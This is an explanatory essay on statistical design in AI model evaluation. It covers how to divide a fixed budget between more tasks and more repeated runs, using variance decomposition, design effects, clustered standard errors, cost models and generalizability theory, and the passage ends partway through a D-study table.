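# Few tasks run many times or many tasks run once: what each design can show in AI capability evaluation

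## What varies when a model is tested, and what is the score meant to describe?

In an AI evaluation, a model attempts a set of tasks, a grader marks each attempt, and the evaluator reports a score, usually the share of attempts that passed. Attempts take time and money, so the evaluator can run only a limited number and has to decide how to divide them among tasks. With 500 attempts, the evaluator could run 10 tasks 50 times each or 500 tasks once each. Both designs produce 500 graded results and a percentage, but the two percentages support different claims about the model.

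*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that researchers usually run each task once when they test agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. Explaining the benefits and drawbacks of this practice requires a few terms.

An *item* is one question, task or scenario in an evaluation. A *run* is one independent attempt by a model at one item. An item's *success probability*, p_i, is the share of runs that would pass if the model could attempt item i without end. Nobody can observe p_i directly, but fifty runs give a decent estimate of it. A single run gives only a pass or a fail. The *score* is the share of runs that passed, averaged over the items.

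The *variance* of a set of numbers measures how spread out they are. It is the average of their squared distances from the mean. Its square root is the *standard deviation*, which has the same units as the original numbers. For a result that is either 1 (pass) or 0 (fail), the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model passes. This is zero if the model always passes or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when the model passes half the time.

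A score would also change a little if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of the score over such imagined repeats. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it beside every score and gives the usual formula for a *95% confidence interval*, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Over many repeats, about 95% of these intervals contain the true value. If a model passes 300 of 500 items, with one run each, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), about 2.2 percentage points, and the interval runs from roughly 56% to 64%.

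However, "did the whole exercise again" could mean running the same 500 items a second time or drawing 500 new items and running those. The 2.2 points in the example are right for new items. For the same items, the true figure is smaller whenever some items are harder than others. So before anyone can say how uncertain a score is, they have to say what they would allow to change when the test is repeated.

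### Why a model can pass and fail the same item

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a toy customer-support agent that looks up the order with probability 0.64, escalates the case with 0.20, asks a clarifying question with 0.14 and denies the request with 0.02. A setting called temperature controls how even these probabilities are. Halving it raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.87, and doubling it lowers that probability to 0.45. The chosen token becomes part of the text the model reads at the next step, so an early difference affects everything after it.

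Runs can differ even when the temperature is set to zero, so that the software always takes the likeliest token. Computers round the numbers they add, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which in turn depends on details such as how many requests the server processes together. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case where the two leading candidates for the next word were "know" and "have". On one hardware setup "know" led by about six percentage points, and on another "have" led by a hundredth of a point. Across 12 hardware setups, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 points, with no random sampling. When the researchers switched to more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on that contest disappeared.

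Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such split on an item that asked an agent to add a method to a class in Django, a Python web framework. Two runs at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched only a single file whose location it had assumed, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed. The researchers attribute the opposite outcomes to this small difference in wording. A single pair of runs can't really establish that, because the runs could have diverged further at many later points, but it does show that one item can produce both results under the same settings. Early splits are typical. For one of their models, the median split came at token 5 at the normal temperature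 and at token 56 at temperature zero.

The environment a model runs in varies too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a setup in which the computing cluster killed any task that exceeded its memory allowance, even for a moment. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of cluster errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to solve the tasks. Anthropic's engineers also had the impression that pass rates shifted with the time of day, but they did not measure this. Scores would still vary a lot in a perfectly steady environment. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents operating business software, resets the software to an identical state before each run. A Qwen model still scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

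Some of these conditions vary from run to run and others are fixed, which affects what p_i means. A passing memory spike is part of the run-to-run noise, while a memory limit that the evaluator sets once and keeps is part of the item. When Anthropic removed the limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose by 6 percentage points, partly because the agent could now use approaches that the old limits had ruled out. Temperature is also a fixed condition that affects the score. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of items at its normal temperature and 20.4% at zero. A success probability therefore describes a model together with its settings, tools and resource limits, and an item counts as the same only if it is run under the same conditions.

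### Why items differ in difficulty

A model's p_i may be close to 1 on one item and close to 0 on the next, partly because the items differ in subject matter. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, analyzed the answers of 22 models to GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found chemistry particularly difficult. The question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to how hard the questions were for the models, which makes it hard to pick a few "representative" items by eye.

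Scores also depend on how a model usually approaches a task. One Terminal-Bench item asks for a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some models start by installing many data-science packages, which crashes the task under tight memory limits before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and avoid the crash. Some items are hard because they are faulty. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Repairing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points. A low p_i on a broken item is repeatable, so more runs would not show that the item is at fault.

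### How one score can hide two situations

If Model A always passes the first item of a two-item evaluation and never passes the second, while Model B passes each item half the time, both have an expected score of 50%. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize accuracy in general because it cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

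Suppose Model A always passes one of two items and always fails the other, while Model B has a 50% chance of passing each. If each item is run once, Model A always scores 50%, while Model B scores 50% half the time and otherwise scores 0% or 100%. Five runs per item are enough to tell them apart, since Model B has only about a 1 in 500 chance of passing one item all five times and failing the other all five times. After that, more runs make only Model B's score more precise. Going from one run per item to fifty cuts the standard error of its score on these two items from 35 points to 5. Model A's standard error is zero even with one run per item, so the only way to learn more about Model A is to test it on a third item.

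The *law of total variance* puts this contrast into a formula. Pick an item at random, run it once, and let Y be the result, 1 or 0. The variance of Y equals the variance of the success probabilities across items, plus the average run-to-run variance on a fixed item. In symbols, with E standing for the average over items:

Var(Y) = Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)] = σ_b² + μ_w

The first part, σ_b², is the *between-item variance*, which measures how much the success probability differs from item to item. The second, μ_w, is the *within-item variance*, which measures how much results vary from run to run on the same item, averaged over the items. The table adds a Model C, which passes one item 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time.

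| | p_1 | p_2 | Expected score | σ_b² | μ_w | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The totals agree because, for pass/fail results, the total depends only on the expected score. One run per item is therefore enough to estimate the total, but not how it splits between σ_b² and μ_w. To estimate the two separately, an evaluator needs at least two runs on some of the items.

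Real benchmarks show the same contrast in milder form. NIST compares two tasks from a reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One asks about small tables of data, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models' results varied less from run to run on the table questions than on the logic questions, but more from question to question. Results on a benchmark can also be fairly close to Model A's. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

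Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the within-item part. In Miller's example, a model answers true/false questions, and its success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so σ_b² is 1/12 and μ_w is 1/6. At temperature zero, leaving rounding effects aside, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every p_i above one half becomes 1 and every p_i below it becomes 0. This reduces μ_w to zero but triples σ_b² to 1/4. The total is unchanged, because the within-item variation has moved into the between-item part, which more runs can't average away.

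The vocabulary isn't settled. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses "prediction noise" for variation between answers to the same question and "data noise" for variation from the choice of questions. Zhou and colleagues call roughly the same two kinds of variation "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

### Two things a score can describe

The two meanings of "doing it again" correspond to two targets named in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's expected score on exactly the items in the set. *Generalized accuracy* is its expected score over the wider population of items that the set represents.

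The same average can estimate either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, so a percentage alone doesn't show which one its author meant. The two estimates differ in their error. For benchmark accuracy, only run-to-run variation makes the score uncertain, because the mix of easy and hard items is fixed. For generalized accuracy, the variance between items also counts, because the evaluator might have drawn an easier or harder set. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found wider confidence intervals for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions, but the same data could not show that either model was better at questions of that kind.

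Driving theory is a case where benchmark accuracy is the right target. Learner drivers in New South Wales, Australia, sit a computer-based knowledge test. According to Transport for NSW's *Road User Handbook* (2022), the test draws 45 questions at random from a list of 600, which applicants can read beforehand. Service NSW's *Licence publications* page offers the questions and answers for download. If a tester wants to know how well a candidate, human or machine, knows that list, the score doesn't need to generalise to other questions. A score from a single sitting depends partly on which 45 questions are drawn. Asking all 600 removes that uncertainty and leaves only the question of whether the candidate would answer the same way on another day, which more runs can settle. To judge whether someone can drive, the state relies on a hazard test and a driving test with an examiner, not on knowledge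 of the list.

The claim that a model can do software engineering is broader, because it covers tasks outside the test. Anthropic notes that people commonly use SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects, to compare the software engineering capabilities of leading models. People who read such a comparison want to know how the model would do on the next request in their own code, which is not in the set. Few of them care about the Django item for its own sake. The score is therefore meant to describe generalized accuracy, and the particular items matter only as a sample.

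Some writers think this is nearly always the case. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper for general readers, argues that what matters is the average over a whole "question universe", not the average on the questions that happened to be in the test. NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator, which seems better because people have good reasons to care about some fixed lists, like the driving questions. But when a claim is about what a model is capable of, readers usually assume Miller's interpretation.

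Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a hypothetical, infinite population, but almost no benchmark is a random sample from any population. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this about their own study, which used the most recent public problems from the practice site LeetCode. The nearest population they could define was the problems released in one window of time, and they had taken all of those. They call it an idealization to treat the problems as a sample from a wider population, and they report results both for that population and for the fixed set. A confidence interval for generalized accuracy therefore accounts for chance in which items were drawn, but only among items of the kind the benchmark contains. It doesn't account for ways that real software work may differ from those items.

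Running 10 tasks 50 times each can measure accuracy on those 10 tasks very precisely. How much the results reveal about other tasks depends on how much the probability of success varies from task to task, and 10 tasks are too few to estimate that variation well. Whether this is a good use of 500 attempts depends on whether the claim is about those 10 tasks or about tasks beyond them. Every later comparison between more runs and more tasks depends on the same distinction.

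## How much precision does another run buy, compared with another item?

An extra run and an extra item both make a score less noisy, but usually by very different amounts. We can calculate the difference from the law of total variance and the fact that the average of n independent results with the same variance has 1/n of that variance.

### The variance of a score

Suppose an evaluator draws N items at random from a large population and runs each R times. One run of item i has variance p_i(1 − p_i), so the average of R independent runs has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/R.

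The evaluator might have drawn a different item, so p_i varies too, with variance σ_b². Across the whole population of items, the run-to-run part averages μ_w/R. The law of total variance adds the two, so the average result on one randomly drawn item has variance σ_b² + μ_w/R. The score is the mean of N of these averages. If the evaluator drew the items independently of one another, taking the mean divides the variance by N:

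Var(score) = (σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N = σ_b²/N + μ_w/(NR)

More items shrink both terms. More runs shrink only the term that contains μ_w.

This formula is for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so σ_b² drops out:

Var(score on the fixed set) = μ_w/(NR)

Here μ_w is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over the items in the set. Both formulas assume that runs of the same item are independent. Zhou and colleagues point out that this fails if the company serving the model reuses stored answers or changes the service partway through the test.

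In this invented example, a model passes half of all runs, with σ_b² = 0.15 and μ_w = 0.10. These two values must add up to 0.25 because the results are pass/fail with a mean of one half. The table shows three ways to allocate 500 attempts.

| Design | Variance for new items | Standard error for new items | Standard error for the fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items × 50 runs | (0.15 + 0.002)/10 = 0.0152 | 12.3 points | 1.4 points |
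| 100 items × 5 runs | (0.15 + 0.02)/100 = 0.0017 | 4.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 500 items × 1 run | (0.15 + 0.10)/500 = 0.0005 | 2.2 points | 1.4 points |

For the fixed set, precision depends only on the total number of attempts, so all three designs are equally precise. But they measure accuracy on different sets of items, one with 10 items and another with 500.

The 10 × 50 design gives an imprecise estimate of performance on new items. The choice of items contributes 0.015 to the variance of that estimate and the runs contribute 0.0002, so almost 99% of the variance comes from having only ten items. Spending 50 more attempts on five extra runs per item would lower the standard error by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, while spending them on an eleventh item would lower it by more than half a percentage point.

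*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a rule for dividing a budget of B attempts among N items. The variance of the mean score is σ_b²/N + μ_w/B, where σ_b² is the between-item variance and μ_w is the average within-item variance. Dividing the attempts differently changes only the first term, so the best design uses as many items as possible and repeats them only when no new ones are left. In the paper's example, with 400 attempts and a between-item variance five times the within-item variance, running 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 items 40 times each.

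The same paper also gives a standard error formula that divides by the total number of runs, as if every run were a new item, and suggests that five runs per item make the estimate much more stable. That is wrong for generalized accuracy. For the design with 10 items and 40 runs each, the formula gives a standard error nearly six times too small.

### How much a repeated run is worth

Two runs of the same item tend to agree, because an easy item is still easy the second time. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly they agree. It is the correlation between two runs of one randomly drawn item. Both runs pass with probability p_i², since they are independent once the item is fixed. Their covariance is therefore the average of p_i² minus the square of the average p_i, which is σ_b². Dividing by the variance of a single run gives

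ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + μ_w)

In the example, ρ = 0.15/0.25 = 0.6.

If all NR runs were independent, the variance of the score would be (σ_b² + μ_w)/(NR). The true variance is larger by a factor called the *design effect*. Dividing the true variance by the independent one gives (Rσ_b² + μ_w)/(σ_b² + μ_w), which simplifies to

Design effect = 1 + (R − 1)ρ

The idea comes from household surveys. Kalton, Brick and Lê's *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* credits the statistician Leslie Kish with introducing the term "design effect" in 1965. Surveyors save on travel by interviewing several households in each village. Neighbors resemble one another, so a second household in the same village adds less information than a household in a new village. The village corresponds to an item and the household to a run. In the paper's most extreme example, surveyors ask people whether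 they have access to a clinic in their village. Everyone in a village gives the same answer, so interviewing more than one household there adds nothing.

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent results that would give an equally precise estimate. A text on clustering from Carnegie Mellon University uses the example of married couples in which both spouses are always the same age. A survey that asks both spouses in n couples whether they are over 65 gets 2n answers, but its effective sample size is n.

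For 10 items with 50 runs each, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.6 = 30.4, and the effective sample size is 500/30.4, about 16. The evaluator could therefore have estimated performance on new items just as precisely by running 16 or 17 items once each. With 100 items and five runs each, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is 147.

Treating the 500 runs as independent, which ignores the design effect, gives a standard error of 2.2 points in every design. For 10 items with 50 runs each, that is less than a fifth of the true standard error for new items and about 60% too large for the fixed set. Zhou and colleagues note that a confidence interval computed this way does not correctly measure the uncertainty in either case.

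Unlimited repetition would remove the μ_w term completely and leave a variance of σ_b²/N. The *variance ceiling* is the ratio between the variance with one run per item and this limit:

Variance ceiling = (σ_b² + μ_w)/σ_b² = 1 + μ_w/σ_b²

In the example, repeating runs can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1.67. This limit always equals 1/ρ, so N items, however often they are run, give at most the precision of N/ρ items run once. Ten items here give at most the precision of 16.7. Because the standard error is the square root of the variance, repetition can shrink it by at most 23% in this example. Doubling the number of items halves the variance, so whenever ρ is above 0.5, twice as many items with one run each give a more precise estimate than the original items with infinitely many runs.

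If every item either always passes or always fails, as with Model A, μ_w is zero and ρ is 1, its maximum. The design effect then equals R, so 500 runs spread over ten items give the same precision as ten independent results. If half the items pass, the standard error for new items is 15.8 points whether the evaluator runs each item once or fifty times.

If instead every item is a coin flip, as with Model B, σ_b² and ρ are both zero. Another run then adds as much precision as another item, however many times the item has already been run. All three designs have a standard error of 2.2 points, both for new items and for the fixed set. An evaluator who knew this beforehand could learn as much from running a single item 500 times as from running 500 items once, but finding out that all items are equally hard requires testing many of them.

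### Miller's advice for language models

Miller's 2024 paper appears to be the first to set out this reasoning for language models. Miller notes that adding questions is the simplest way to reduce the variance. If the set of questions is fixed, one option is to run each question several times, which Miller calls resampling. Miller advises adding runs until μ_w/R is much smaller than σ_b², since further runs then have little effect.

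In Miller's example of evenly spread success probabilities, where μ_w is twice σ_b², two runs per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half and six cut it by five-ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Repetition helps less when σ_b² = 0.15 and μ_w = 0.10. Two runs then cut the variance by a fifth, five cut it by about a third, and the limit is 40%. These figures help an evaluator decide when to stop repeating a fixed list of questions. They aren't a reason to spend money on repeats when it could buy new questions.

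Miller's other option removes μ_w entirely. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the evaluator can look up the probability the model gave to the correct token. This probability is p_i itself, so looking it up once is as informative as unlimited runs. In the example, this would lower the standard error from 2.2 to 1.7 points for 500 new items and to zero for the fixed set. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities and works only if the model answers without first reasoning in writing, so evaluating agents still requires repeated runs.

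### Items that come from the same source

The variance formula assumes that the evaluator drew each item independently, which isn't true of many benchmarks. Reading-comprehension tests include several questions about each passage, and MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, contains the same problems translated into many languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so the second question partly repeats the first, as a second run of an item does.

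To include this in the formula, split σ_b² into the variance between sources, σ_s², and the variance between items from the same source, σ_v². With S sources, m items from each and R runs of each item, the variance of the score is

σ_s²/S + σ_v²/(Sm) + μ_w/(SmR)

Extra items from the same sources don't reduce the error due to σ_s², just as extra runs don't reduce the error due to σ_b². Suppose a third of the 0.15 in the example is variance between sources, so that σ_s² = 0.05 and σ_v² = 0.10. If 500 items come from 25 sources, with 20 items per source and one run per item, the standard error is 4.9 points instead of 2.2. This is larger than the standard error for 100 unrelated items with five runs each.

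Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences that allows for this. It starts from the usual variance and adds a term for every pair of questions from the same source. The term is positive when both results fall on the same side of the average and negative when they fall on opposite sides. If results within a source are unrelated, the terms roughly cancel and the standard error is about the same as usual. If results within each source are always the same, each source counts as a single observation.

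Miller compared the two standard errors on three benchmarks, using results from Anthropic models. The last column of the table is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Sources | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
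| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,800 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but a much smaller effective sample size. On MGSM, ten translations of one problem give about as much precision as three unrelated problems. These results come from one developer's models, so the exact figures may not carry over to others, but the gap between DROP's question count and its effective sample size is too large to ignore.

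Agent benchmarks often have the same structure. *AgencyBench* (2026) has 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, or about four per scenario. If tasks from one scenario were as closely related as MGSM's translations, the 138 tasks would count as roughly 70 independent tasks. Relationships between items may also be hard to see. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found evidence of *local dependence*, which means that results on some items remain related even after allowing for each model's overall ability. Clustered standard errors can correct for this only if the evaluator knows which items belong together.

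Uneven group sizes increase the design effect. Kalton and colleagues give an example with five villages, an average of 20 households in each and a ρ of 0.05. If every village had exactly 20 households, the design effect would be 1.95. If the villages had 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households, it would be 2.25, because each household in the largest village adds less information.

Evaluators who know which categories their items fall into can also gain precision by *stratifying*, as survey statisticians do, which means fixing in advance how much of the sample comes from each category. This reduces the effect of σ_b² on the standard error, although σ_b² itself is, as Miller describes it, a property of the population of questions that the evaluator cannot change. Suppose half of the population consists of easier items with an average success probability of 0.7, and the other half of harder items with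 an average of 0.3. An evaluator who draws exactly five items from each half can't end up with eight easy ones by luck. In the example, this lowers the standard error of the 10 × 50 design from 12.3 to 10.6 points. Kalton and colleagues show that stratifying in proportion to the population never reduces precision and usually increases it. But the evaluator has to know each category's share of the population, and for AI tasks that is often a guess.

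### When a new item costs more than a run

So far, every attempt has cost the same and new items have been free. In practice, someone has to write an item, check that it is solvable and build a way to grade it. Let a new item cost c_p and each run cost c_g. N items with R runs each then cost N(c_p + Rc_g), so a budget of C pays for C/(c_p + Rc_g) items. Putting this number in place of N gives

Var(score) = (σ_b² + μ_w/R)(c_p + Rc_g)/C

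Multiplying out the brackets produces four terms. Two of them, σ_b²c_p and μ_wc_g, don't depend on R. The term Rσ_b²c_g grows with R, because money spent on runs can't buy items. The term μ_wc_p/R shrinks with R, because the runs become less noisy. The sum of a growing term of this kind and a shrinking one is smallest where they are equal, so the best number of runs is

R* = √(μ_w c_p/(σ_b² c_g))

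If an item costs as much as 100 runs, R* in the example is √(0.10 × 100/0.15), or about 8. The next table shows the results of different choices of R with a budget worth 10,000 runs.

| Runs per item | Items the budget buys | Standard error for new items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 5.0 points |
| 3 | 97 | 4.3 points |
| 8 | 93 | 4.2 points |
| 20 | 83 | 4.3 points |
| 50 | 67 | 4.8 points |

At these costs, running each item only once is a mistake. Running each item eight times instead means having only six fewer items, and it lowers the standard error by a sixth. The exact number of runs hardly matters, since anything from 3 to 20 comes within 4% of the best result. Zhou and colleagues also found that it made little difference in their own data. With σ_b² = 0.15 and μ_w = 0.10, a second run per item is worth paying for when an item costs more than three runs.

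Survey statisticians have used the same formula for decades. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong's *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey* takes it from Kish's 1965 work, where it gives the best number of households to interview in each village. They applied it to a survey in Laos in 2002 and 2003, in which pairs of interviewers spent a month in each village. The organizers had chosen 15 households per village, mainly for practical reasons. In urban areas, adding a village cost $95 and adding a household cost $24. With a ρ of 0.05, the formula gives an optimum of nine households, but 15 was 94% as efficient.

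Pettersson and Sisouphanthong also warn against reading the formula too precisely. Costs are never as simple as two fixed prices, and estimates of ρ are uncertain. A single survey also measures many things, each with a different ρ and therefore a different best number. AI evaluators face a similar problem because two models can have different values of σ_b² and μ_w on the same items.

Benchmark items can be reused, which spreads their cost across models. If an item costs as much to create as 100 runs and 20 models are tested on it, each model's share of that cost equals only five runs, and R* falls from about 8 to about 2. High values of R* therefore apply mainly to items that evaluators use once or twice, perhaps because the items would lose their value if they leaked into training data.

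### Long agent tasks

Tasks that take a person hours or days are a lot of work to build. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a set of 130 web-search tasks for agents, took at least 1,000 hours of human labor, or nearly eight hours per task. For *AgencyBench*, a separate panel of four experts reviewed every task, and the final set included only the tasks they all agreed on.

Some evaluations have very few long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a task AI models can handle, measured by the time a human expert would need. It notes that its estimates for longer tasks rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more. If results on such tasks varied as much as in the example, the standard error would be about 16 points even with unlimited runs. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses only two purpose-built scenarios: a 32-step attack on a corporate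 network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

Runs of long tasks are expensive as well, and R* depends on the ratio between the two costs. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, gives figures from AISI's study for the best run of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the corporate network. It cost about $80, took around 10 hours and completed 22 of the 32 steps. Suppose that building a scenario like this takes an expert two weeks, or 80 hours, at $100 an hour. The item would then cost $8,000, which is 100 runs, and R* would again be about 8 if the variances were those of the example. An item that cost the same to build but only $1 to run would have an R* of about 73. (When runs earn partial credit, as here, the formulas still hold if μ_w stands for the average variance between runs of the same item, which is no longer p_i(1 − p_i).)

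So evaluators who run a few long tasks several times each may well be spending their money sensibly. R* identifies the best way to divide a budget, but even the best division can give results far too imprecise to support a claim about other tasks. With a budget that pays for five long tasks and eight runs of each, the standard error for new tasks is 18 points.

An evaluator who has already run every item in an existing benchmark can only add repeats, but the repeats don't have to be identical. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared ways of dividing a budget on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. One design made every call three times with the same prompt. Another used a 30-question pilot to decide what to add next. It added new questions until they ran out, and then different wordings of the prompt.

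The design with three identical calls had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the design with varied prompts. Under the variance formula, using a third as many questions can increase the standard error by a factor of at most √3, or about 1.7, so the largest gaps must have other causes, probably including the varied prompts. With one fixed prompt, the error stopped falling once all the questions had been used. Varying the prompt eventually halved that remaining error. Identical repeats can't do this because they leave any effect of the wording in place.

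Messing's projections for AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which other AI models grade the answers, also show that identical repeats can add little precision. Using three prompts and three grading models instead of one of each would lower the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and running everything eight times would lower it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

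### Why a pilot needs at least two runs

The intraclass correlation, the variance ceiling and R* all depend on σ_b² and μ_w, which an evaluator doesn't know at the start. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that an evaluator with only one run per item can't tell a real weakness on an item from bad luck.

With two runs per item, μ_w is half the share of items on which the runs disagree, because the two runs of item i disagree with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i). Suppose a pilot runs 100 items twice, and the model passes both runs on 40 items, fails both on 40 and splits on 20. Then μ_w is half of 20%, or 0.10. The items' average results are 1, 0 or 0.5, and their variance is 0.20. Run-to-run noise accounts for μ_w/2 = 0.05 of that variance, which leaves σ_b² = 0.15.

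Without the subtraction, σ_b² would be a third too large here. The formula Mustahsan and colleagues print for σ_b² omits it. The omission has little effect on their results because they ran most questions 64 times, but anyone using the formula on a pilot with two runs would underestimate the value of repetition.

A pilot with 100 items gives only a rough answer. The 95% confidence interval for the share of splits is about 12% to 28%, which puts μ_w between 0.06 and 0.14. If adding an item costs as much as 100 runs, R* could be anywhere from 6 to 11. Because the curve is so flat, choosing 6 or 11 when the best value is 8 would raise the standard error by less than half a percent. A pilot with ten items is much riskier, because about one time in nine it would show no splits and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that repetition is useless.

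Zhou and colleagues tested how well such pilots work on their programming problems. They estimated the intraclass correlation from two or three runs on half of the problems and compared it with the intraclass correlation on the other half. The estimates were off by about 0.10 on average. Using all five runs on both halves reduced the error only to 0.08, because most of the error came from differences between the two sets of problems. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, using it to decide whether more repetition is worthwhile, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

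## What did psychometrics and experimental psychology learn about sampling items?

A pilot that runs one model twice on each item separates run-to-run noise from differences between items. Educational testers have more sources of variation to separate, because a student's mark in a practical science exam depends on the student, which experiments the exam included, who marked them and how the student was doing that day. Experimental psychologists have a similar problem with their *stimuli*, the words, faces or pictures that participants respond to. Both fields worked out decades ago which kinds of repetition make a result more general, and both found that researchers often use the wrong kind.

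### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory, the older approach, treats a score as a true value plus a single error term. *Generalizability theory* splits that error by source and predicts how it would change under a different design. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published a book on the theory in 1972, and Brennan's *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* applies it to practical exams.

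The *object of measurement* is whatever the tester wants to tell apart, such as students in an exam or models in an AI evaluation. A *facet* is a kind of measurement condition that could have been different, such as the tasks or the examiners. A facet is *random* if the tester treats its conditions as a sample from a larger set, and *fixed* if the claim covers only the conditions in the test. The *universe score* is the average score a student or model would get over all the conditions the tester wants to generalize to. A model's universe score is its generalized accuracy if items are random and its benchmark accuracy if they are fixed.

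A *G-study* (generalizability study) estimates how much variance comes from each source. A *D-study* (decision study) then uses those estimates to project the error of other designs, including ones nobody has tried.

In an AI evaluation where every model attempts every item, items are *crossed* with models. Runs are *nested* in each pair of model and item, because the third run of one model has nothing in common with the third run of another. A single result is then a sum of five parts:

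Result = overall mean + model effect + item effect + model-by-item effect + run effect

Each effect has a variance. The evaluator wants to measure the variance between models, σ²(m). The item variance, σ²(i), is large if some items are hard for every model. The model-by-item variance, σ²(mi), is large if models find different items hard. The run variance, σ²(r:mi), is the within-item variance μ_w, averaged over models. For a typical model, the between-item variance σ_b² equals σ²(i) + σ²(mi).

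*Absolute error* is the difference between a model's score and its universe score. *Relative error* is the corresponding difference after subtracting the average of all the models from both, so it concerns only how models compare. If an item is equally hard for everyone, it lowers all the scores together and adds nothing to relative error. With N items and R runs of each,

Relative error variance = σ²(mi)/N + σ²(r:mi)/(NR)

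Absolute error variance = σ²(i)/N + σ²(mi)/N + σ²(r:mi)/(NR)

The second formula is the one-model variance formula with σ_b² split in two. Brennan also defines two coefficients that run from 0 to 1. The *generalizability coefficient* is σ²(m) divided by the sum of σ²(m) and the relative error variance, and suits claims about rankings. The *dependability coefficient* uses the absolute error variance instead, and suits claims about levels.

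### A small G-study and D-study

Suppose 20 models attempt 100 items twice each. The G-study starts from *mean squares*, which measure how much averages differ, multiplied by the number of runs in each average. Each model's average includes 200 runs, and each item's includes 40. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Source | Mean square | What it equals on average | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|
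| Runs | 0.10 | σ²(r:mi) | 0.10 |
| Model by item | 0.20 | σ²(r:mi) + 2σ²(mi) | 0.05 |
| Items | 3.80 | σ²(r:mi) + 2σ²(mi) + 40σ²(i) | 0.09 |
| Models | 2.20 | σ²(r:mi) + 2σ²(mi) + 200σ²(m) | 0.01 |

The evaluator works down the table, subtracting what is already known. For example, the model-by-item component is (0.20 − 0.10)/2 = 0.05. The top row requires at least two runs per item, as in the one-model pilot.

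The D-study puts these components into the error formulas. The design in the first row of the next table uses 10 attempts per model, and the designs in the other three rows use 500.

| Design | Relative standard error | Absolute standard error | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items × 1 run | 12.2 points | 15.5 points | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 10 items × 50 runs | 7.2 points | 11.9 points | 0.66 | 0.41 |
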